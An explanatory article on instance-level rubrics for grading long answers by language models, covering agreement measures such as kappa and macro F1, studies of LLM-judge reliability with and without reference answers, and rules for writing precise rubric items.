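# Instance-level rubrics for grading free-text answers: how they are built and whether they make automated grading more reliable

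## What is an instance-level rubric, and how is agreement between graders measured?

An instance-level rubric is a list of grading criteria for one particular question. Researchers and developers use these rubrics to grade long answers by language models, for which no answer key could list every acceptable wording. The grader is usually a language model too. The older alternative is to use the same scoring scheme for every question.

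Suppose a model is asked "Why does the Moon have phases, and why is there no eclipse every month?" It explains the phases correctly and in pleasant prose, then adds that eclipses are rare because the Sun, Earth and Moon seldom line up. One way to grade this answer is to rate its helpfulness from 1 to 5. *Rubric-Based Evaluation*, from the documentation of Ragas, a software library for testing language models, has typical wording for such a scale. An answer earns a 3 if it is "mostly accurate but lacks clarity, thoroughness, or minor details", and a 4 if it is accurate and clear with only minor omissions. One grader will consider the missing explanation of why the three bodies seldom line up a minor omission and give a 4. Another will give a 3, and you can't tell from either score what the answer lacked.

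The other way is to check the answer against a short list:

1. It states that the Sun lights one half of the Moon, and that the phases come from how much of that half is visible from Earth.
2. It does not put the phases down to the Earth's shadow.
3. It states that the Moon's orbit lies at an angle to the Earth's orbit around the Sun.
4. It states that an eclipse needs a new or full moon close to the points where the Moon crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit.

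The answer meets the first two criteria and misses the last two. Graders can still disagree, perhaps about whether "seldom line up" is enough to meet the fourth, but their disagreement is then limited to one sentence and one criterion.

Each line of the list is a rubric item, and a grader's decision on one item for one answer is an item verdict, usually "met" or "not met". A judge is a language model that grades answers, and a human grader is a person who does the same. Either may also receive a reference answer, which is an example of a good answer to compare with. For the Moon question, that could be a good paragraph from an astronomy textbook. It would show the grader one way to answer well, but not which parts of it an answer must contain.

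### One judgment or several, one question or many

Rubrics differ in how many judgments they ask for. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgment, and an analytic rubric asks for a separate judgment on each criterion. They also differ in how far their criteria carry over to other questions. Generic criteria fit any question, domain-level criteria fit all questions of one kind or subject, and instance-level criteria fit one. The two properties are independent, so every combination is possible:

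| | Holistic | Analytic |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "How helpful is this answer, from 1 to 5?" | Accuracy, clarity and completeness, each from 1 to 5 |
| Domain-level | "How well does this explain an event in the sky, from 1 to 5?" | "Names the physical cause"; "Corrects the usual misconception" |
| Instance-level | One score from 1 to 5, with each level describing an answer to the Moon question | The four items on the Moon |

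In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a further form, which they call atomic. An atomic item is a single yes-or-no proposition, so the grader decides only whether the answer does something, not how well. Instance-level rubrics for language models often take this form, as the Moon list does.

Comparisons between rubrics can mislead because the two properties so often change together. InfoBench, a dataset of instructions with answers from five language models, is an example. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) describes how three experts graded its answers to 50 instructions in two ways. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 under a general rubric, and they answered yes-or-no questions specific to the instruction.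 The second method both splits the judgment up and fits it to the task, so if graders agree more under it, either change could be the reason.

The terms are also used loosely. "Question-specific", "prompt-specific", "instance-specific" and "task-specific" mostly mean the same thing. However, the metric that Ragas calls domain-specific applies one rubric to a whole dataset, and its default wording is generic enough to suit any question. Its instance-specific metric accepts a separate rubric for each question, but the documentation's example, a request for an email declining a meeting, has a top level that describes a highly professional and well-written email, which would fit any business email. Attaching a rubric to one question does not make its content specific to that question, so the label a study uses is a poor guide to what its graders' rubrics contained.

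### The classroom origins of rubrics

Both distinctions come from educational assessment. *Appropriate Criteria*, Brookhart's (2018) review of rubrics in higher education, separates analytic from holistic rubrics and general from task-specific ones. Her example is an essay on how an author draws a character. With a general rubric, a grader might check whether the student used relevant evidence from the text to support conclusions about the character, which works for any novel. A task-specific rubric would list the passages the student should have found and the conclusions to draw from them. In the terms used for language models, the general rubric is domain-level and the task-specific one is instance-level.

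Brookhart would call the Moon list a checklist rather than a rubric, because it is a set of yes-or-no decisions. She defines a rubric as describing what work looks like at several levels of quality. Researchers working on language models have dropped that requirement, so classroom findings about "rubrics" are often about a rather different instrument.

These findings are also mostly about general rubrics. A teacher can share a general rubric with students before they start work, but a task-specific rubric would give away the answers, so it can be used only for grading. Only three of the 51 instruments in the 46 studies that Brookhart reviewed were descriptive and task-specific.

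Classroom evidence on consistency between graders is mildly encouraging. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) cites the best-known review, by Jonsson and Svingby (2007), as finding that rubrics raise agreement between human graders. The gain is largest when the rubrics are analytic and task-specific and come with sample answers or training for the graders. Jeong (2015) notes that most studies find a gain in reliability, but also reports a concern in the literature that a rubric alone does not guarantee one.

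Brookhart's later review found no pattern linking the type of rubric to reliability. Several of the studies she reviewed reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Task-specific rubrics for astronomy questions reached 0.76, but detailed task-specific point schemes in physics reached only 0.41. Among general analytic rubrics, one for speeches reached 0.92 and one for the introductions of psychology papers 0.33. Because the review covered so few task-specific cases, its result is weak evidence against Jonsson and Svingby. Brookhart adds that nearly every study reported good experiences with the instrument it used, possibly because disappointing ones went unpublished.

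Training may matter as much as the type of rubric. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) describes an examination in which medical graduates wrote notes on patients. In the pilot study, disagreement between graders accounted for 76% of the variance in scores. The organisers then trained graders for twice as long, and the share fell to 12%. In another study in the review, 25 graders in groups of five applied a rubric to 75 pieces of student work on information literacy, and their kappa was 0.41. Classroom studies therefore give some reason to expect that criteria fitted to the question help graders agree, but they cannot cleanly separate the effect of the criteria from that of the sample answers and training that often came with them. These studies also concern people grading students, and an automated judge may respond to a rubric differently.

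### Measures of agreement

"Agreement" can refer to different comparisons. Human-judge agreement is how closely a judge's verdicts or scores match those of human graders. Inter-judge agreement is how closely several judges match one another, and it can be high even when they all differ from human graders. Validity is separate from agreement and concerns whether the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Reddy and Andrade call reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity, since graders can agree perfectly about the wrong thing.

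Medical statistics uses the terms "validity" and "reliability" a little differently. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) notes that agreement with a gold standard is often called validity, and agreement between two raters reliability. That usage makes sense where a laboratory test can settle the diagnosis. For long answers, the "gold standard" is usually another grader who can make mistakes, so closely matching that grader does not establish validity.

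The common measures are easiest to follow on one set of numbers. Suppose a judge and a human each give verdicts on the same 100 rubric items:

| | Human: met | Human: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Judge: not met | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

**Percent agreement** is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. Here it is 60 plus 20 out of 100, or 80%. It is simple, but it overstates the reliability of careless graders. A judge that marked every item "met" without reading the answer would still agree with this human 68% of the time.

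**Cohen's kappa** corrects for that. Write $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if both graders assigned verdicts at random but kept their own proportions. The judge marks 72% of items "met" and the human marks 68%, so both would mark "met" on 0.72 × 0.68, or about 49% of items. Both would mark "not met" on 0.28 × 0.32, or about 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. This means the two graders achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A judge that always marks "met" has a kappa of 0, and one that agrees less often than chance has a negative kappa.

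**Macro F1** measures how well the judge identifies "met" and "not met" items, treating the human verdicts as correct. Of the 72 items that the judge marked "met", the human agreed on 60, a precision of 0.83. Of the 68 that the human marked "met", the judge found 60, a recall of 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 0.86. For "not met", precision is 20 out of 28, recall is 20 out of 32, and F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, about 0.76.

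Macro F1 gives "not met" the same weight as "met", although the human used it less than half as often. The judge that marks everything "met" would get an F1 of 0.81 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which average to a macro F1 of 0.40. Unlike kappa, macro F1 does not correct for chance agreement, so coin tosses score around 0.5 when the two verdicts are equally common. The macro F1 of 0.76 and the kappa of 0.52 therefore describe the same performance on different scales, and neither is the stricter measure of it.

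**Krippendorff's alpha** extends chance correction to any number of graders. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all the graders' verdicts pooled together. With only two graders it is close to kappa, here about 0.53, and it is mainly used for panels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha for a set of judges and kappa for each pair of them. An alpha calculated only from judges measures how much they agree with each other, so a high value doesn't show that people would agree with the panel.

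**Correlation** can be used when graders give scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores. For every pair of answers, it compares which one each grader scored higher. Ten answers make 45 pairs. If the judge and the human order 36 of them the same way and 9 the opposite way, tau is (36 − 9) / 45, or 0.6. Some versions of tau correct for ties.

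Both kinds of correlation ignore a constant difference in severity. Nagl points out that the correlation can be 1 even when every grade is three points too high, an error that doesn't affect a ranking but can determine who passes. Huynh and colleagues chose tau over kappa because tau ignores such differences. They wanted to know whether automated judges and people preferred the same answers, even though the two tend to use the same scale differently, with the judge's scores bunched together or shifted up or down.

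Educational researchers distinguish between consensus, where graders' scores match, and consistency, where their scores correlate. One of the studies in Reddy and Andrade's review suggests that consistency may be enough for a total grade, while feedback on single criteria needs consensus. An instance-level rubric produces both a total score and judgments on single criteria. A developer can use a uniformly harsh judge to find out which of two models is better, but not to find out whether an answer omitted a particular warning.

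### Why figures from different studies cannot be ranked

Keep the judge's errors as they were, 12 items wrongly "met" and 8 wrongly "not met", and change only how the matching verdicts divide:

| Both say met | Both say not met | Percent agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 78 | 2 | 80% | 0.06 | 0.53 |

Percent agreement stays the same while kappa falls almost to zero, an effect statisticians call the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) calculated kappa for pairs of equally accurate graders and found that the effect becomes evident once one verdict makes up more than about 60% of all verdicts. It recommends another statistic, AC1, which changes little as one verdict becomes more common. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* discusses the problem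 in safety grading, where nearly every verdict on a question such as "did the model refuse?" may be "no", and reports percent agreement alongside the corrected figures.

The low kappa in the last row still reflects a real problem, because the judge found only two of the 14 items that the human marked "not met". Despite the 80% agreement, the judge is bad at catching omissions, though it may be adequate for someone who only wants to confirm that most answers are mostly complete.

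The gap between percent agreement and kappa is large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences between answers. Percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human labels 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was 24 points on a second benchmark and 10 points on a third.

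The formula for kappa shows where such gaps come from. A little algebra gives

$$P_o - \kappa = \frac{P_e\,(1 - P_o)}{1 - P_e}$$

so the gap widens as chance agreement rises and as graders disagree more. Gemini's two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.69. Two equally common labels would give 0.5, so the labels must have been lopsided, although the paper itself attributes the gap to balanced ones.

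There is also no rule of thumb for converting between raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, whereas the 100 items above gave 80% and 0.52. Reddy and Andrade's review mentions both a kappa of 0.70 and a raw agreement of 70% as acceptable levels, but these thresholds are not equivalent. The judge in the worked example comfortably meets the raw agreement threshold but falls well short of the one for kappa. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of judges that diagnose pupils' mistakes in mathematics tutoring, also uses a kappa of 0.70, but only as a benchmark for interpretation and explicitly not as a universal standard.

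Agreement figures also depend on choices made before any formula is applied. In one study of oral presentations in Brookhart's review, graders gave the identical score 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.36. Counting scores one level apart as agreement raised these to 98% and 0.80. How a study treats undecidable cases also affects the figures. *Agreement Is Not Validity* kept "not applicable" as a regular label, on the ground that declining to diagnose is a decision a judge can get right or wrong. A study that dropped those cases would measure agreement on a different set of verdicts.

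Studies may differ most in the human grades they use for comparison. Some use a single expert's grade, others a majority vote or a mean. Nagl recounts a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. An automated grader compared with the average is therefore measured against a much more reliable standard than one compared with a single professor. Few of the legal studies that Nagl surveyed report how well their human graders agreed with one another. Without that figure, a kappa of 0.52 is hard to interpret, because it would be respectable on items where two experts reach 0.50 with each other but poor where they reach 0.85.

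## Why is one scoring scheme not enough for long answers?

A criterion such as "accurate and complete" fits every question because it doesn't specify what any particular answer must contain. Each grader has to decide that, so two careful graders could give the Moon answer a 3 and a 4. This matters less for short answers, which have little room for omissions. A long answer can make a dozen claims, and graders using the same scale can disagree about which of them the question required and how much to deduct for a mistake in each.

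People with the same training may fill the gaps in a shared scoring scheme in similar ways. A language model fills them with whatever it learned in training, so it should grade better when it could have answered the question itself.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this dependence. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with long reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts then marked 1,200 answers by six language models as correct or incorrect. Five of those models also served as judges of the same answers. Because the experts had graded the judges' own attempts, the researchers could separate the questions each judge could answer from the ones it could not. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts:

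| Judge | Questions it could answer: no reference | With expert reference | Questions it could not answer: no reference | With expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did little better than chance on the questions it could not answer. A correct reference answer recovered most of the lost performance, and the small Qwen model with a reference could outperform GPT-4o without one. Letting a judge write its own reference did not help on these questions, where GPT-4o's kappa with a self-written reference was 0.13.

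These models date from 2024, and current ones could answer many more of the questions. The same weakness would then presumably appear on harder questions, which developers need for testing new models.

A judge without a good standard can still grade an answer on its surface features. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings that judges prefer longer answers and score too generously. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports the same generosity in experiments in three languages.

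Surface grading can happen even when the judge model can recall the relevant facts. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes an investor pitch for an after-school tutoring company in China. Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9. Both praised its professional tone and formatting but missed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. The researchers then had the judges write down background facts about the subject before grading, and the ban came up. Claude's score fell to 6.5, and a third judge, GPT-5.1, gave 3.7. Gemini still gave 9.9, on the ground that the pitch turned the policy to its advantage. The judges could recall the ban, but nothing in the original criteria had prompted them to check for it.

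### How far judges agree with one another

The argument comes from a large experiment on how well judges agree. Thirty-two language models wrote answers to 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The same three judges scored every answer from 1 to 10 on each of five criteria. They repeated this at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations, none of them by a human.

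The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.99. They agreed much less on single answers, where the average Pearson correlation was 0.72. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which also falls when one judge is consistently harsher than another, was 0.67.

Averaging explains much of the gap between agreement on models and agreement on single answers. Each model's score covers 100 answers, so disagreements over single answers largely cancel out. The models' mean scores also ranged from 1.2 to 7.8, which made them easy to rank. Such a ranking is reliable enough for choosing between two very different models, but the scores are a noisier signal when used to reward single answers in training. Agreement also tended to be lower for the better models, whose answers had fewer obvious faults.

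The tasks came from WritingBench, a benchmark that generates a checklist of criteria for each task, though some of the criteria are hardly specific. Those for a Gothic horror story included suspense, coherence, style and grammar. Because the judges already had these checklists, the experiment doesn't compare instance-level rubrics with a single scoring scheme. Its most useful result here comes from the test in which the researchers removed the shared criteria.

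Song and colleagues tested this on answers from two of the 32 models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between judges was about 0.24. When the judges shared five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under them, it rose to 0.62. The rise is about 62% of the final figure, and they conclude that the rubric's structure alone restores 62% of total agreement. But correlations do not divide neatly into shares, and two models are a small sample, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the percentage.

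This supports the claim that graders left to choose their own standards choose different ones, but not the claim that detailed criteria make judges agree more than headings do. When Claude wrote a full rubric for the other two judges, the correlation between those two went from 0.59 under shared headings to 0.61 on one model's answers, and from 0.68 to 0.65 on the other's. Judges can evidently agree about "style" without first deciding what good style is for the task.

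The effect of domain knowledge varied by field. When the judges wrote down what they knew and built criteria from it, their correlation rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing but fell by 0.06 in literature. Song and colleagues explain that education and academic writing have professional standards on which informed judges converge, while knowledge of fiction brings out differences of taste. This explanation is plausible, but each field had only 12 to 19 tasks. The gains are also hard to reconcile with the overall results, in which the correlation fell by 0.22 for one model's answers and 0.14 for the other's.

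Song and colleagues interpret this overall fall in agreement as evidence that the judges' earlier agreement was based on surface impressions. Another possible explanation is that judges who write their own criteria grade different things. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which scores were more accurate without human grades.

### Moving the knowledge into the rubric

With an instance-level rubric, the rubric's author needs to know what a good answer contains, so the judge doesn't have to. In a medical example from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which uses rubrics to train language models, an answer earns credit for identifying a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive way to detect stones in the ureter. A judge that knows nothing about urology can check whether the answer names that scan. If the rubric item only required "the most sensitive scan", the judge would have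 to know which scan that is.

The rubric's author can research the question once, consulting sources and colleagues, and the judge can then use the rubric to grade every answer. The judge no longer needs expertise in urology, because its task is to check whether the answer makes the points listed in the rubric. This is easier, but the judge must still recognise a point in unfamiliar wording and detect whether the answer later contradicts it.

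Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, provide some evidence that the knowledge matters more than the fit to the question. They compared three ways of grading long answers in ten datasets:

- a five-level scale with general criteria for the task
- a checklist of yes-or-no items generated from the question alone
- a list of points drawn from a reference answer and weighted by importance.

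Scores based on points from the reference answer matched GPT-4o's ranking of the answers by quality better than checklist scores did on all ten datasets, and better than scores on the general scale did on nine. The checklist, although specific to the question, did worse than the general scale on all ten. On financial questions, for example, Spearman's correlation with the ranking was 0.55 for the points, 0.28 for the scale and 0.12 for the checklist. A model that writes a checklist from the question alone can add only what it already knows, which may be no more than the judge knows. Because people did not rank the answers, the comparison is little evidence of how well the judge's scores would agree with human ones.

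Moving the knowledge into the rubric also makes its author's mistakes more harmful. Krumdick and colleagues edited correct reference answers to reach a wrong conclusion. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with the correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. MT-Bench supplied 40 reference answers for its mathematics and reasoning questions, all written by GPT-4, and 15 of them had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. A rubric based on one of those 15 would lead to the same mistake each time it was used.

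A judge also does not always follow the reference answer or rubric it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct name in a reference answer with an incorrect one and told judges to grade by it. Grading became much less reliable because the judges relied on their own knowledge instead, and common changes to the prompt did not fix this. Overriding the supplied answer or rubric is useful when it is wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a judge do this. But a judge with incorrect information may also override a correct rubric, so the grade again depends on the judge's knowledge.

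### Why not simply supply a reference answer?

Correct reference answers helped judges a lot in *No Free Labels*, but they may not replace rubrics for long answers. The study deliberately used questions with unambiguous answers and left out the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Many questions that call for a long answer have several good ones. A reference answer shows only one, so a judge may penalise a good answer for being different.

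Even short factual answers can be marked incorrect when they are correct but differ from the reference. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined 26 answers that a dataset had marked incorrect by comparison with its references but that human annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that saw only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with facts retrieved from outside sources gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger sample from the same dataset, the researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were correct.

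Legal questions produced a similar imbalance. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to questions that had an official answer. They agreed on 88% of the answers, but the judge was stricter in nearly all the disagreements. It rejected 15% of the answers that the humans accepted and accepted only 3% of those the humans rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required.

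Longer answers can differ from a reference answer in more ways that don't matter. A textbook paragraph on the Moon might give the length of the lunar month and use the technical name for the points where the Moon crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. A judge comparing an answer with that paragraph could deduct marks for leaving out both. A rubric writer can include the tilt of the Moon's orbit as a criterion and leave out the other details. *RubricHub* (2026) prompts a model to generate rubrics using the reference answer in this way, as "authoritative context, not content to be copied".

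A carelessly written rubric can still have the same problem. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which proposes a method for testing rubric items, gives the example of a question about which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime. A proposed item required two separate steps of reasoning. One response pointed out in a single step that only 29 is not divisible by 3, which is enough to answer the question. Splitting that argument in two to satisfy the item did not improve the response, so the method rejected the item.

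Unlike a single reference answer, a rubric can also explicitly allow for alternatives. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests language models' advice on students with challenging behaviour. Its criteria list different evidence-based approaches, and a response succeeds if it meets at least one. Requiring several could favour vague advice that touches on everything over advice that applies one approach clearly. Each rubric covers a category of similar cases, but the same rule would work for a single question. For legal examinations, Nagl recommends separate paths through the rubric for alternative solutions. Graders would then judge later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, so one early mistake doesn't lose the candidate marks at every later step.

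### The case that strong judges need little detail

If capable judges already know what a good answer looks like, detailed criteria may add little. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. They used eight datasets with human scores on 34 criteria, such as fluency and logical correctness, and gave judges increasingly detailed prompts. The simplest prompt requested an overall quality score, the next named the criterion, and the fullest also defined the criterion and described what each score meant.

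GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge, had a correlation with human scores of 0.414 with the simplest prompt, 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.469 when it gave the full description. The description helped Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, more, raising its correlation from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 did slightly worse with it. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so if stronger judges need less explanation of familiar criteria, current ones should need even less than GPT-4 Turbo did.

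The results are evidence against the assumption that longer rubrics are better, but not against instance-level rubrics, because the added detail was generic. In the paper's example, a story earns 3 out of 5 for logicality if it "roughly makes sense", which a capable judge could have guessed from the word "logicality". None of the descriptions listed what a particular answer had to contain, and the judges received no reference answers.

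The paper also reports that GPT-4 Turbo's scores for logical correctness had a correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with only 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. The weaker judges consistently gave high scores to illogical answers. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that a judge must be able to solve a task to grade its solution, which is the same dependence that *No Free Labels* measured. This fits the argument for moving knowledge into the rubric.

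A stronger judge will supply a better standard for more questions, and a rubric will add less knowledge on those questions. But a rubric also contains the examiner's decisions about what an answer should do. For example, the examiner decides whether a good answer to the Moon question must explain where the Moon crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, and a judge with perfect knowledge of the Moon could still decide otherwise. Testing whether strong judges benefit from such decisions requires human grades and criteria written for each question, as in the benchmarks MultiChallenge and BiGGen Bench.

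## How is a rubric item written?

If an examiner decides that a good answer about the Moon must mention the tilt of its orbit, the rubric item has to say so precisely enough that a judge applies it as intended. Several teams that build rubrics have published their instructions to item writers, and most of the rules guard against a specific grading mistake.

### The parts of an item

The main part of a rubric item is a statement about the answer that a grader can judge true or false. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two items from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. One is "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", which adds 7 points. The other is "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose", which subtracts 8, because too much of this blood thinner can cause dangerous bleeding. The sign shows whether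 the writer wants the content included or left out, and the size of the number is the item's weight.

Many items also include examples or acceptable alternatives. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on questions about digital privacy, safety and security. In one question, a user asks how a "bridge", an unlisted way into the anonymity network Tor, can hide the use of Tor if governments can find bridges too. An item worth 5 points requires the answer to state that "pluggable transports" disguise the traffic, and gives obfs4 and Snowflake as examples. With these examples, a judge can recognise an answer that names Snowflake without using the general term. The item introduces them with "e.g.", so an answer can name other transports instead.

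Writers also have to decide how explicit an answer must be. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi dialect and culture, has a separate field for this in every item. In HelpBench, an item that begins with "States that" requires a fairly explicit statement, while one that begins with "States or implies that" does not. For example, one user had an elaborate routine for destroying sensitive files that began by moving them into an encrypted folder, which was unsafe because recovery tools may still find the originals outside the folder. One item deducted 5 points from any answer that "states or implies" that the approach is secure. The answer under review never called it secure, but it did call it "thorough", "reasonable" and "valid", so the researchers marked the item as met. If the item had begun with "States that", the answer probably wouldn't have lost the points.

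Items about faults are easy to word backwards. In HelpBench, an item with negative points describes the fault, as in "States that blocking is not possible on Y (-5)". If the item instead read "Does not suggest that blocking is impossible (-5)", a good answer would satisfy it and lose five points. Meiklejohn and colleagues also rule out "Falsely states that...", since the points already show that the claim is unwelcome. In the instructions in *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating rubrics, many items about faults instead begin with "Does not". This works if the points are positive and an answer earns them by avoiding the fault.

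### What the writing rules prevent

The table shows typical pairs of weak and better wording, adapted from three sets of instructions. The pairs about Bob and Larry, the list and the president come from *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning problems. The others are in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026). Its rules largely repeat those in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), so the two papers are not independent support for those rules.

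| Rule | Weak | Better |
|---|---|---|
| One claim per item | Names Washington as the first US president and notes his two terms | One item for each fact |
| State the answer | Mentions the capital of Canada | Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa |
| Describe something observable | Has clear formatting that is easy to read | Uses a bullet-point list |
| Count nothing twice | "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob" | "Bob is the victim" and "Larry was the killer" |
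| Require no outside search | Names a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics | Names Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz or Anne L'Huillier |
| Stay true over time | Names the current US president | Names the 47th US president as Donald Trump |

**Each rubric item should contain only one claim.** If an item contains two claims and an answer gets only one right, graders have no correct verdict to give. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), in which a company grades its own medical assistant on HealthBench, includes two answers that each met half of an item but received different verdicts. In the first conversation, a user demanded a final cause for a headache and refused to give further details. The item required the response to answer the query and recommend professional advice. The assistant said that it could not make a diagnosis and recommended seeing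 a professional, and the item counted as met. In the second, about a patient with haemophilia, the item required the assistant to recommend a clotting-factor treatment and give a specific dose. The assistant recommended the treatment without a dose, and the item counted as not met.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026), which describes a method for generating and refining rubrics, recommends that each item contain exactly one requirement that an answer can fail independently. This is a better test than the common tip of looking for the word "and". By this test, some long items should stay whole. In GIM's version of the puzzle about carrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one item describes all three crossings of the solution. Splitting it would give credit for the first step of a plan that goes wrong at the second. Splitting also changes the weighting, because a writer who turns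 one idea into four items and gives each the usual points makes that idea count four times as much, perhaps without meaning to.

**An item should state the correct answer.** If it only says "Mentions the capital of Canada", the judge has to know the capital, and an answer that says "Toronto" arguably meets the item because it does mention a capital. In a similar example from HelpBench's instructions, the item should say that blocking is possible, because an answer that says blocking is impossible would still meet "States whether or not blocking is possible".

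*OpenRubrics* (2025), another method for generating rubrics, has the opposite rule. Every item must be a universal principle, and any item containing names, places, numbers or historical facts is invalid. An item could require the response to identify the capital correctly but could not contain the word "Ottawa". Such items are easier to reuse, but the judge again has to supply the knowledge.

**Self-contained wording.** An item should also make sense without the rest of the rubric, because some judges receive one item at a time. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical cases, the judge receives the case, the answer and a single item. "Gives the other reason as well" is clear to someone reading the whole list, but this judge's input would not show which reason the writer meant.

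**Observable content.** Two graders can disagree about whether an answer is "clear", but they should agree about whether it contains a list. However, replacing "Is clear" with "Uses a bullet-point list" may change what the item measures, because a badly organised list meets the new item and a lucid paragraph fails it.

A writer may need a detailed rule to define such a quality, as in HelpBench. Every rubric there includes the item "The most important information is at the beginning". Under the judge's instructions, the item is met if the opening contains all the key facts worth 5 points, or any of the key errors worth −5. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it can give credit for a mistake. The answer about destroying files earned 3 points on this item because it opened by wrongly calling the user's unsafe method thorough. Even with such instructions, the judge's scores had a lower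 correlation with the researchers' on tone and presentation (0.78) than on factual items (0.96).

**Two items should not check the same fact**, because an answer that misses it loses points twice. The haemophilia rubric has an item worth 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first sentence or two, and another worth −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. An answer that never mentions emergency help therefore scores 20 points lower than one that opens with it. The items differ slightly, since an answer that gives the instruction late fails only the positive one. The writer may also have wanted a penalty larger than the 10 points that HealthBench allows for one item.

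Some rubrics pair an item that rewards stating a fact with one that penalises contradicting it. The HelpBench rubric on destroying files gives 5 points for stating that the method is not completely effective and −5 for suggesting that it is secure. On these two items, an answer that warns the user scores 5, one that doesn't mention the issue scores 0, and one that offers false reassurance scores −5. By contrast, the negative item in the haemophilia rubric describes an omission, so an answer that doesn't mention the point already gets the lowest score.

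When a writer lists alternatives, the wording should show whether the list is complete. The Nobel item can name exactly three people because only three won the prize. HealthBench's emergency item accepts a call to 911, to emergency or intensive-care staff, or to a hospital's rapid response team, depending on the setting. An open list introduced by "for example" is fairer when the writer cannot foresee every good answer, but the judge then needs enough knowledge to recognise an unlisted one.

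The judge must be able to grade an item using only the item and the answer. An item that requires "a real published study" would need a search, and one that requires "the correct total" would need a calculation. Rubricon's rules also require that a grader can check each item without specialist knowledge. Many factual items can meet this requirement by stating the correct answer, but it is much harder to meet for an item such as "Explains why the treatment suits this patient", where there may be many good explanations.

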